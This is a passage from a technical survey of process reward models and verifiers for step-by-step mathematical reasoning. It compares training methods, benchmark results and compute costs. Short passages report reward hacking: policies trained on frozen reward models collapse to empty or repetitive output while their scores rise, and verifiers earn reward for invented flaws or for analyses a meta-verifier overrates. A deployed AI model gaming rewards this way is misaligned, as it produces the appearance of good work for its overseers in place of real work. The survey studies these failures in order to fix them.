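The strategy score probably helps, since the scores are lowest when it counts for little. But no column matches the main results of 40.0, 33.3 and 84.8, which combine the best AIME 2024 score, from $\alpha = 0.8$, with the best MATH-500 score, from $\alpha = 1.0$. The main results may come from a separate run. If they don't, and $\alpha = 1.0$ was the real setting, the advantage over the human-chosen examples falls from 4.7 points to 3.0, assuming the same GPQA score. The paper doesn't test removing alignment, quality or coherence, so it is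 unclear whether all three are useful.

The paper is also unclear about which traces ReasonFlux-PRM ranked. One appendix says it ranked the OpenThoughts collection, while another mentions the 59,000 Gemini traces that the older PRMs ranked. If the first is right, the smaller model learned from R1 when ReasonFlux-PRM selected the traces and from Gemini in the other cases, and R1 may simply have been the better teacher.

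ReasonFlux-PRM's scores clearly separate R1's traces from Gemini's, but this is similarly doubtful evidence that it recognises quality, because it trained on R1's traces and might have learned to recognise R1's style. The separation also doesn't show which source a student model should learn from. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) found that another score, the probability that the student model gives to a whole trace, can rank teachers in the wrong order when the traces are long and come from several models. A better test would compare the PRM's scores for right and wrong traces, or careful and careless ones, from the same model.

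### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N

Zou and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO, using three different rewards. The table shows accuracy averaged over 16 runs.

| Policy | Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right answer only | 12.9 | 11.1 | 73.6 | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 12.9 | 13.3 | 74.8 | 32.4 | 33.4 |
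| | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 16.3 | 17.1 | 77.2 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Right answer only | 50.2 | 38.3 | 89.6 | 47.1 | 56.3 |
| | With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 51.2 | 40.8 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 58.5 |
| | With ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 54.6 | 44.2 | 94.8 | 51.6 | 61.3 |

ReasonFlux-PRM beat the outcome reward by an average of 3.8 points for the ordinary model and 5.0 for the reasoning model, close to the 4.5% in the abstract. It also beat the older PRM in all eight comparisons. These results are better evidence than the data-selection experiment because the gains are consistent and averaging over 16 runs reduces the noise, though the number of AIME problems is still small.

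The baseline for the reasoning model may have been weak. DeepSeek reported 55.5% on the 2024 AIME and 92.8% on MATH-500 when it released the model. After further training on right answers alone, the model scored lower on both, and the version trained with ReasonFlux-PRM also scored slightly lower on AIME. Different test settings could explain this, but Zou and colleagues give no scores for the policies before training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from improving on the original model and how much from avoiding a drop during further training.

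As $\beta$ increased from 0.1 to 0.8, the ordinary model's MATH-500 score rose steadily from 73.6% to 76.8%. Its AIME 2025 score rose, fell and rose again, with changes of one or two problems. PRM size also mattered. With the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the ordinary model scored 73.8% on MATH-500 and 30.8% on GPQA-Diamond, no real improvement over the outcome reward.

Fine-tuning made a larger difference than the choice of reward. With the outcome reward alone, reinforcement learning brought the ordinary model to 74.0% on MATH-500, or to 84.8% when the model was first fine-tuned on 1,000 traces chosen by ReasonFlux-PRM. Replacing the outcome reward with ReasonFlux-PRM's added another 5.0 points. The experiment didn't test fine-tuning on other traces, so the 10.8-point gain shows that learning from long traces helps, but not that choosing them with this PRM does.

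For best-of-N selection, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote up to 16 answers to each problem. ReasonFlux-PRM picked better answers than Skywork's PRM, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and majority voting on all four tests, and its lead grew with the number of answers. Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 6.3%, again without naming the baseline. The answers came from a model they had fine-tuned in the data-selection experiment. If that was the version trained on data ReasonFlux-PRM had selected, the PRM was scoring answers unusually similar to its own earlier selections.

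The paper also gives step scores for two traces on the same problem, which asks for the largest value of $\frac{1}{b^2} - a^2$ when $a$ is between −6 and −2 and $b$ is between 3 and 5. In the incorrect trace, the policy minimises $-a^2$ instead of maximising it. The score falls from 0.895 to 0.297 at that step and stays below 0.3 for the rest of the thinking trajectory. In the correct trace, the policy reaches the answer and then repeats the whole calculation. The repeated steps score between 0.927 and 0.989, so the PRM evidently didn't penalise the redundancy. Neither trace contains a mistake that the policy later corrects.

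### Tests by other researchers

No other group seems to have repeated the data-selection experiment, but two have tested the released PRM in other ways. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 verifiers on expert-labelled proofs by leading models. It averaged each verifier's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps, so a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B scored 53.1% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 57.6%. The harmonic means of the same two accuracies were 22.4% and 42.4%, which implies that ReasonFlux-PRM accepted about 93% of correct steps but caught only about 13% of wrong ones, while the Qwen PRM caught about 28%.

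The test used final proofs rather than thinking trajectories, and it converted scores into verdicts with a fixed threshold that may not suit ReasonFlux-PRM. Still, the result fits how the model's labels work. A wrong step in a proof can score well for alignment and coherence because it is usually on topic and follows smoothly from the previous step.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, tested ReasonFlux-PRM-7B on the long traces it was designed for. They collected pairs of traces by reasoning models in which both answers were right, so that a verifier couldn't succeed by predicting correctness. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better trace of each pair based on the validity and efficiency of the reasoning. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B matched 62.5% of its 1,497 choices, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B matched 46.3%, slightly below the 50% expected by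 chance. This is good evidence that ReasonFlux-PRM captures something about long traces that the older PRM misses, though the choices were made by another model rather than by people.

Their own verifier, the Thinking Reward Model, reached 88.6%, but it had trained on 103,000 pairs judged by the same model. To prepare each pair, they turned both traces into graphs in which each step points to the later steps that depend on it. The judge then compared a summary of each graph and the path that led to the answer. This method can represent a branch that the policy abandons or two branches that it later combines, without assuming that the steps match those of a final response. The verifier itself reads the plain trace and learns from the usual loss for preferences, where $G$ is its score and $y^+$ is the better trace:

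$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(G(x, y^+) - G(x, y^-)\big).$$

The verifier gives the whole trace one score instead of scoring each step. It was trained only on traces with correct answers, but it also helped choose between correct and incorrect answers. When it chose from 16 Qwen3-8B answers to each 2024 AIME problem, its choice was correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% for a single answer.

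Zhang, Li and colleagues also used ReasonFlux-PRM as a reward for training three policies. This is the closest thing to a replication of the reinforcement-learning result from Zou and colleagues. Wrong answers received no reward, and the PRM could change the reward for a right answer by at most a fifth. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, ReasonFlux-PRM raised average accuracy for the three policies by 0.8, 0.5 and 2.8 points in mathematics, and by 0.2, 2.2 and 1.9 points in science and general reasoning. These gains are smaller than the 3.8 and 5.0 points that Zou and colleagues reported, but the PRM had less influence on the reward here and the policies were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. The Thinking Reward Model gave larger average gains for every policy, between 2.0 and 3.9 points. It also took less computing time, because ReasonFlux-PRM has to calculate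 its step and strategy scores separately.

Other researchers have kept the step scores but changed how the scores relate to each other. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) criticises PRMs for classifying each step without modelling how each prefix depends on the previous one. It combines step labels with outcome labels and models how the reasoning moves from one state to the next. It also describes an earlier method that tracks only the first invalid state, which isn't enough when a trace later returns to a valid one.

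## Using a verifier that writes out its checks

When a trace returns to valid reasoning, a verifier can also keep track of it by describing the return in words. Unlike a discriminative PRM, a *generative* PRM writes out its reasoning about a step before it gives a verdict, such as "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability it assigns to the positive verdict.

### From a written check to a score

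Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, average this probability over several checks. Let $v_{1:t}$ be the verifier's written checks of the steps in a prefix $h_t$. With $N$ independent sets of checks, the score is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P\big(\text{Yes} \mid h_t,\, v^{(i)}_{1:t}\big).$$

Four checks that give probabilities of 0.98, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.05 produce a score of 0.74. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, introduced a verifier called ThinkPRM that judges every step in words but gives only one number, at the end. They append the question "Is the solution correct?" to the finished check and compute

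$$r = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

They found that these scores tend to sit close to 0 or 1, so averaging a few checks works much like counting votes.

Writing out its checks lets the verifier redo a calculation or compare a step with an earlier one, which a discriminative PRM has to do in a single pass. For the six-step trace, a good verifier could write that step 3 counts the multiples of 15 twice, that step 5 subtracts the surplus, and that 2418 is therefore right.

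Current generative PRMs have had little training in this. The instructions behind ThinkPRM's training data tell the model to stop once it finds an incorrect step, so a verifier that followed them would reject the six-step trace at step 3 and never reach the repair. The training set has 514 flawed examples but only 625 wrong steps, so if each flawed example contains at least one wrong step, over 400 of them contain exactly one. GenPRM's labels also treat every step after a hopeless one as hopeless, and the model that wrote its training checks ended by identifying the earliest error.

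The verifier's own text can also cause errors. Khalifa and colleagues found that after ThinkPRM labels one step incorrect, it is more likely to reject later steps, an effect they call step label interference. In a long trace, one false alarm near the start could affect more than a hundred later verdicts. Length itself may also be a problem, as it was for the critics tested on DeltaBench.

### Learning from checks that agree with the labels

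A reasoning model that hasn't been trained as a verifier can write checks, but not reliably. When Khalifa and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs to judge solutions, 13–19% of its outputs contained no usable verdict. In some, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and in others it solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift a model's score by three or four points.

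Their remedy was to fine-tune the 14-billion-parameter model on a small set of written checks. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote checks of solutions from PRM800K, and they kept a check only if it gave a verdict on every step, all the verdicts matched the human labels, and it was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped once they had kept 1,000 checks, which used about 8,000 human labels, or 1% of PRM800K. Fine-tuning took an hour and a half on one A100 processor and reduced the share of unusable outputs to about 2%.

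ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than the main baseline, a discriminative PRM built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. When 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers guided a search on 100 MATH problems, ThinkPRM led by about 5 points. Outside mathematics, it led by 8% on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems, which amounts to only about seven and nine problems. Training ThinkPRM on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 improved its results in mathematics but made them somewhat worse in other domains.

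ThinkPRM's published ProcessBench scores aren't comparable with most others. Khalifa and colleagues report 87.3 and 85.7 on the two hardest parts of the benchmark, but a later paper gives the same verifier 53.9 and 52.9. The higher scores are probably for judging whether the whole solution is correct, while the benchmark's usual score requires the verifier to find the first wrong step. Random guessing gets 39.1 and 32.7 in Khalifa and colleagues' tests, which is far too high for a task that requires naming the exact step.

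Zhao and colleagues started from rollout labels instead of human ones. They sampled between 32 and 128 continuations per step and compared the success rate after the step with the rate before it:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}.$$

A step counts as good if $P_t \ge 0.8$. Suppose the success rate in the six-step trace is 1 before step 3, and the double count in step 3 lowers it to 0.125 for the weak corrector and 0.875 for the strong one. The rule marks step 3 as wrong for the weak corrector but right for the strong one. This rule is stricter than the one-success rule, which would probably accept step 3 for both, but it still misses mistakes that the completer usually repairs.

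The reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis of each step and a short Python program to test it. Zhao and colleagues ran the program and added its output to the text before the model continued. They then used consensus filtering, keeping only examples where the model's judgments agreed with the rollout labels. This removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples.

The program can catch errors that the written analysis misses. In one example, a solution replaces cos 86° with sin 2°, when the correct value is sin 4°. The verifier's analysis accepts the substitution, but the program finds that the two values differ, and the verifier starts to reconsider.

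The table shows ProcessBench scores for versions of the 7-billion-parameter verifier.

| What the verifier writes before its verdict | Checks averaged | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.0 |
| Analysis and code | 1 | 75.2 |
| Code only | 8 | 69.6 |
| Analysis only | 8 | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | 8 | 80.5 |

The first two rows are good evidence that writing out the checks helps, because both versions were trained on the same 23,000 examples. Most of the benefit comes from the analysis, and running code adds a point or two. The labelling rule has a similarly small effect, with the one-success rule giving a single-check score of 73.2 instead of 75.2.

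Qwen's discriminative PRMs score 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. GenPRM beats the smaller one because it finds more errors. On Omni-MATH, it found 63.5% of the first errors, compared with 55.2% for the smaller Qwen model, but it accepted only 77.4% of the correct solutions, compared with 83.0%. The extra false alarms would be especially harmful on long traces. Averaging eight checks raised GenPRM's figures to 70.0% and 85.1%.

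Neither verifier was trained or tested on thinking trajectories in these experiments. Ordinary models wrote the solutions in both training sets and in the answer-selection tests, and ProcessBench contains only short solutions. Like the filter in Lee and colleagues' experiments, ThinkPRM's filter probably also favours short solutions, and its token limit adds to the effect.

### Rewarding only the verdict on the answer

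ThinkPRM and GenPRM both need step labels to filter their training data. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that needs no such labels. The verifier reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the answer is right. The reward is 1 if this last prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it labeled the steps.

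Training uses GRPO, which reinforces every token in a check, including the step labels, when that check earns more reward than the average for the same solution. If checking steps carefully makes the final prediction more accurate, careful checks earn more reward on average, and training makes them more common.

Fan and colleagues support this with an argument from information theory. Let $D$ be whether the answer is right, $Y$ the true step labels, $R$ the verifier's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything, and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $I$ measures how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity are removed by knowing another.

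1. Before writing, the verifier's uncertainty about the answer is $H(D \mid R)$.
2. If its final prediction is wrong with probability $P_e$, the uncertainty that remains after writing is at most $H_b(P_e)$, the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $P_e$. The written reasoning must have supplied the difference.
3. Some of that information might have nothing to do with the steps, but no more than $H(D \mid Y, R)$, which is how uncertain the answer would be to someone who knew all the step labels.

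Therefore

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

Suppose the initial uncertainty is 0.9 bits, the final prediction is wrong 5% of the time, and the last term is 0.2 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least $0.9 - 0.29 - 0.2 = 0.41$ bits about the step labels.

The bound is true but too weak to explain the method's success. Since $D$ has only two possible values, the right-hand side cannot exceed one bit, while identifying the first error in a ten-step solution can take more than three bits. A verifier that solved the problem itself and compared answers could satisfy the bound without checking any steps, because knowing that an answer is wrong gives some information about the steps.

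The experiments are more convincing. Fan and colleagues trained on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. This raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2, and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, its non-reasoning counterpart, from 63.8 to 77.7. A PRM built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained with cleaned-up rollout labels scored only 61.7. Comparisons with older verifiers are less informative because base models have improved quickly. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with no verifier training scored 80.3, while GenPRM-32B scored 77.6 with one check.

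Two control experiments help explain the gain. When the non-reasoning model wrote only labels and no reasoning, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. When Fan and colleagues trained it to solve problems rather than judge solutions, it did slightly better on the 2026 AIME but no better on ProcessBench, so better problem-solving alone doesn't account for the gain.

TIPS can also fail in the way the weak bound allows. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting whether answers were right, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. A version of the same model trained on R1's outputs improved at both. The explanations aren't always right either. Two annotators read the non-reasoning verifier's output on 60 solutions and judged that it had found the first error in 47 and correctly explained it in 38.

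Khalifa and colleagues had tried training only on checks whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. This produced a much worse verifier than selecting checks with step labels, despite providing almost twice as many examples. Reinforcement learning may work better because it repeatedly compares checks of the same solution, whereas their method trained the verifier to copy every check that ended correctly, including lucky ones. The model in that test had only 1.5 billion parameters, so it may also have been too weak to benefit.

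Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on short mathematical solutions and on the actions of software agents, but not on thinking trajectories. The gains for agents were only 2.5 to 5.4 points, probably because an agent can fail by leaving something out, without taking a clearly wrong step. Long thinking trajectories might also weaken the link between correct steps and correct answers, since a wrong step matters less if the policy can correct it.

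Still, parts of the design suit long traces. The instructions tell the verifier to reject a later step only if it relies on an earlier error, so it could mark step 5 of the six-step trace as right. To select an answer, Fan and colleagues first drop those that the verifier predicts are wrong, then take the one with the highest average step label. If the verifier judged the answers correctly, this would keep the repaired trace and drop the one that ends at 2733. With eight short solutions per problem, however, the reasoning model's rate of correct choices rose only from 72.8% before TIPS to 73.3% after.

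### Checking whether the faults are real

A verifier can reach the right verdict but justify it with a fault that doesn't exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a verifier for mathematical proofs. Their verifier lists the problems it finds, then gives the whole proof one score: 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Because it doesn't score individual steps, it isn't a PRM.

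At first the verifier's reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could receive the full reward on a flawed proof while listing flaws that didn't exist. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so some of it may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

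Verifying reported flaws becomes more important as the number of checks grows. Suppose each check has a 2% chance of catching a subtle flaw. If the checks are independent, all 64 will miss it 27% of the time, since $0.98^{64} \approx 0.27$. But if each check also has a 2% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound proof, at least one of the 64 will do so 73% of the time. To label new proofs automatically, Shao and colleagues accept a reported problem only if most of several meta-verifications confirm it, and they lower a proof's label only if enough confirmed reports agree. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling.

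In the setting that used the most compute, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that written checks can guide the search for a proof, but the verifier checked only finished proofs, not the chains of thought that led to them.

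### The cost of checking a long trace

Zhao and colleagues report that GenPRM writes 345 to 503 tokens per step, depending on the problems. Checking every step of a 150-step trace once therefore takes 52,000 to 75,000 tokens, six to nine times the length of R1's average contest trace. Checking the trace eight times and averaging the results takes 414,000 to 604,000 tokens. A guided search with five candidates at each of 150 steps would use 259,000 to 377,000 tokens to check each candidate once, all for a single answer.

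ThinkPRM uses fewer tokens, about 130 per step in its training data, but checking 150 steps would still take around 19,000. Khalifa and colleagues limited each check to 8,192 tokens, after which the verifier has to give its verdict. By then it would have covered only about 64 steps, and it would not check any corrections made later in the reasoning.

Checking less often saves some of this. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that on AIME problems, checking every few steps tended to beat checking every step at medium and high budgets. Dividing the trace into larger steps would also help. If GenPRM wrote no more about a section than about a step, it would need only 5,500 to 8,100 tokens to check a trace in 16 sections, though longer sections would probably need longer checks.

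Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared the computation needed for plain scores and written checks. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 32 answers to each problem from the 2025 AIME, which took 1,434 seconds on one H100 processor. A discriminative verifier scored them all in 1.66 seconds. A generative verifier that checked each answer twice took 3,424 seconds. With one check per answer, it used about 76 times as much computation as the discriminative verifier. The generative verifier had 32 billion parameters and the discriminative one had 1.5 billion, which would account for a factor of about 21 and leave a factor of between three and four for the writing. Both verifiers judged whole answers with the thinking trajectories removed, so checking full traces would take more computation.

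The money spent on checks could also buy more answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express the cost of $S$ answers with $V$ checks each as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V),$$

where $\lambda$ is the length of a check relative to an answer. With $\lambda = 2$ and 32 checks, verifying eight answers costs as much as writing 520. On MATH problems, written checks needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. They helped most on hard problems.

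A plain score is therefore usually the better choice when the answers can be compared and the compute budget is modest, provided the score is combined with a vote. In Montgomery and colleagues' experiment, taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote and 68.8% for a vote weighted by the scores. Written checks became the better use of compute only when the total budget exceeded the compute needed to generate about 35 answers. Even then, step verdicts may not be needed, since a generative verifier that judged whole answers beat a generative PRM in Lee and colleagues' controlled comparison.

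Written checks are easier to justify where voting is impossible, as with proofs, or where someone needs to know what went wrong. A score alone can show which steps to reconsider, but not what is wrong with them. Zhao and colleagues gave GenPRM's criticisms to two ordinary models and asked them to revise their solutions. After three rounds, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 45.7% to 51.5%, but only to 47.2% when the criticisms came from a reasoning model of the same size that had not been trained as a verifier.

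## Learning step scores from final answers and keeping them current

During reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so a verifier trained beforehand soon has to score traces unlike those it learned from. Refitting it on fresh traces would help, but labelling their steps each time would take a lot of work. Several methods therefore learn step scores mainly or entirely from final answers, which are much easier to check. TIPS rewards a generative verifier only for its verdict on the answer, so it could also be refitted this way, but the verifier has to write out every check.

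### Step scores inside an outcome model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that an ORM also provides step scores if its reward has a particular form. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed, while training changes the other, $\pi_\phi$. The reward for a complete answer $y$ to a problem $x$ is

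$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more probable. With $l = 1$ for a right answer and $l = 0$ for a wrong one, the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,l \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y)\big) - (1 - l)\log\big(1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\big).$$

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Each token contributes one term, and a step's reward is the sum of its tokens' terms. Let $q_t$ be the total up to the end of step $t$. To see what it means, average the probability ratio over every continuation $c$ that the reference model might write from that point:

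$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, s_{1:t})\, \frac{\pi_\phi(s_{1:t} \mid x)\,\pi_\phi(c \mid x, s_{1:t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:t} \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, s_{1:t})} = \frac{\pi_\phi(s_{1:t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{1:t} \mid x)}.$$

The reference probabilities of $c$ cancel, and the probabilities that $\pi_\phi$ gives to all continuations add up to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

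$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid x, s_{1:t}\big].$$

The running total is therefore a kind of average of the rewards that the finished answers would receive, similar to a value, and the step reward $q_t - q_{t-1}$ is a form of progress.

This identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the model's own scores for finished answers, but not that either set of scores is accurate. The average gives the most weight to the highest-scoring continuations, especially when $\beta$ is small. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$.

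Suppose the reward model scores every right answer one point above every wrong one, and the reference model is the weak corrector, which reaches 2418 in one of eight continuations after step 4 of the six-step trace. Steps 3 and 4 together then lose only $0.05 \ln 8 \approx 0.10$, whereas an ordinary average of the scores would fall by 0.875. Step 5 restores the lost amount. The implicit reward thus allows a policy to undo a mistake, but it barely penalizes a mistake that the reference model sometimes repairs. The one-success rule for rollout labels has the same weakness.

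Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. Their PRM chose better answers to MATH problems than their own version of Math-Shepherd did. Collecting Math-Shepherd's labels took about 39 times as much computation as training an ORM, and adding those labels to their PRM did not improve it further. Scoring requires running both the trained model and a reference model, but dropping the reference model reduced accuracy little or not at all when the starting model had already been trained on preferences.

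Later comparisons were less favourable to the implicit PRM. Jia and colleagues trained several PRMs on Math-Shepherd's solutions and used them to choose among 8, 32 or 64 answers. The implicit PRM averaged 49.6%, compared with 53.8% for the Math-Shepherd method and 50.2% for a majority vote. It was better than the Math-Shepherd method at finding errors, scoring 32.5 on ProcessBench against 27.8. They criticise the implicit method for giving every step equal credit, since its reward is a plain sum and the loss has the same gradient with respect to each term. Another possible reason for the weaker results is that Yuan and colleagues' training solutions came from one of the models they tested on, while Math-Shepherd's came from other models. If so, implicit rewards would benefit particularly from refitting.

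An even simpler approach gives every step the label of the final answer. *FreePRM* (2025) does this but lets the model divide its probability between "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for steps whose labels may be wrong. Step 3 of the six-step trace is wrong, but it gets the label "right" because the trace ends at the correct answer, 2418. If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.2 and the buffer 0.5, the buffer lowers the average loss on that step from 1.61 to 0.98, so the false label has less influence on training.

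### Updating the reward model with the policy

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains an implicit reward model alongside the policy. Each round has four stages:

1. The policy writes several answers to each problem.
2. A program marks each final answer right or wrong.
3. The reward model trains on these answers and marks.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores together with the answer marks.

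The next round uses answers from the updated policy, so the reward model keeps learning from traces similar to those it will score next. The loop requires problems with checkable answers but no step labels.

If the reward model stays frozen, the policy can learn to keep producing text that the model overrates. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports an extreme example with a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. Policies trained on that PRM's scores ended up writing almost nothing, sometimes only a line break, and received a reward of about 0.65. If the reward model were being updated, the answer check would mark these empty answers wrong, and the next round of training would lower their scores.

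In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) saw a similar failure with two other frozen PRMs. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the policy had learned to repeat itself. But their own PRM, also trained only once beforehand, remained stable, so freezing a reward model doesn't always lead to collapse.

In the same study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests when trained with PRIME and 43.7% when trained with final-answer rewards alone. PRIME scored 5 points higher on MATH but 9 points lower on Minerva Math. Zhang, Shan and colleagues' frozen PRM, combined with final-answer rewards, averaged 49.7%. The frozen PRM's higher average is weak evidence about whether updating a PRM helps, because the methods also differ in how they define and use step rewards.

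### Conditional rewards and the chain rule

That frozen PRM uses conditional reward modelling, which ties the step scores to the final answer through the chain rule of probability. Let $h_t$ be the chance that step $t$ puts the trace into a "wrong state", given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the trace is still sound after step $t$ is

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h_k),$$

and the reward for step $t$ is $\log(1 - h_t)$. The rewards add up to $\log S_T$, the log-probability of a right answer.

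For a trace with a right answer, the loss is $-\log S_T$. For one with a wrong answer whose first error is at step $z$, the loss is

$$-\log(1 - S_T) - \log\Big[h_z \prod_{k<z}(1 - h_k)\Big].$$

The second term requires the position of the first error, which Zhang, Shan and colleagues took from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Without this term, the loss only requires the product to be small for a wrong answer, which the model can achieve with a low factor at any step.

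In their tests, accuracy depended heavily on these labels. When the PRM was used to choose among 128 answers to each MATH problem, the chosen answer was right 56.6% of the time with all the first-error labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. A majority vote scored 44.8%. Conditional reward modelling therefore still depends on step labels, and refitting it on fresh traces would require new rollouts to label at least some of them.

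When trained on all its labels, the conditional PRM usually did slightly better than the alternatives. An ordinary PRM trained on the same data chose a correct answer from 128 candidates 54.6% of the time. In beam search with 100 samples per problem, a conditional PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 64.1% on MATH, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM and 52.6% for an implicit one built on the same model. Reinforcement learning with the conditional PRM as the only reward led to an average of 48.5% on the six tests, about five points more than training on answer marks. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 13 problems instead of 9, but it solved only 10 when answer marks were added to the PRM's rewards, so much of the gain may be chance.

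The method defines a wrong state as one from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. A policy that can correct itself rarely enters such a state, so a false step does not necessarily lead to one. The six-step trace ends at the correct answer, 2418, so the loss lowers $h_3$ and $h_4$ and trains the PRM to accept the double count. If the same trace stops after four steps at 2733, the loss raises the predicted probability that it entered a wrong state during those steps.

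$S_t$ is a product of step scores, so it can't recover after a mistake, however the PRM balances these signals. Step 5 gets a reward of at most zero, as it would if it were a correct but useless remark.

The policy trained with these rewards used phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" more often as its accuracy on MATH rose. Zhang, Shan and colleagues interpret this as growing self-reflection, but their word counts don't show whether the policy corrected any mistakes.

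### Learning from the weakest prefix

Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a trace is only as good as its worst prefix. Their PRM estimates the chance $p_t$ that the first $t$ steps contain an error. It then combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole trace:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training compares $\hat p$ with a label that is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Prefixes with a higher $p_t$ get more weight in $\hat p$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\hat p$ approaches the highest $p_t$, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the mean of the $p_t$ values.

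Taking the highest $p_t$ directly fits the principle best but failed in practice. The last prefix contains the whole trace, so the PRM could predict the answer from that prefix alone. Its error estimates stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped, so it behaved like an ORM.

Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the true prefix labels are the best solution to their loss if $\alpha$ is small enough. In their main experiments they used $\alpha = 1$, which is far from the setting in the theory. At this value, a prefix that is certainly wrong has only 2.7 times the weight of one that is certainly sound. For prefixes with estimates of 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9, the combined estimate is 0.65, between the mean of 0.475 and the maximum of 0.9.

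Jia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions and final answers, scored 40.2 on ProcessBench. The next best method, PQM, scored 38.1 and also used estimated first-error positions. Jia and colleagues had chosen $\alpha$ using the benchmark's MATH problems, and the lead was about one point on the other three parts. PQM was better on the two hardest parts. The new PRM also chose the correct answer 55.2% of the time on average, one point more than the next best method.

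Cleaner labels made a much larger difference. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues labeled each solution in PRM800K by whether it contained any error, but not where. A 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels scored 64.3, close to the score of one trained on the full step labels. When they replaced a fifth of the error-free solutions with flawed ones labeled as correct, the score fell only to 62.0.

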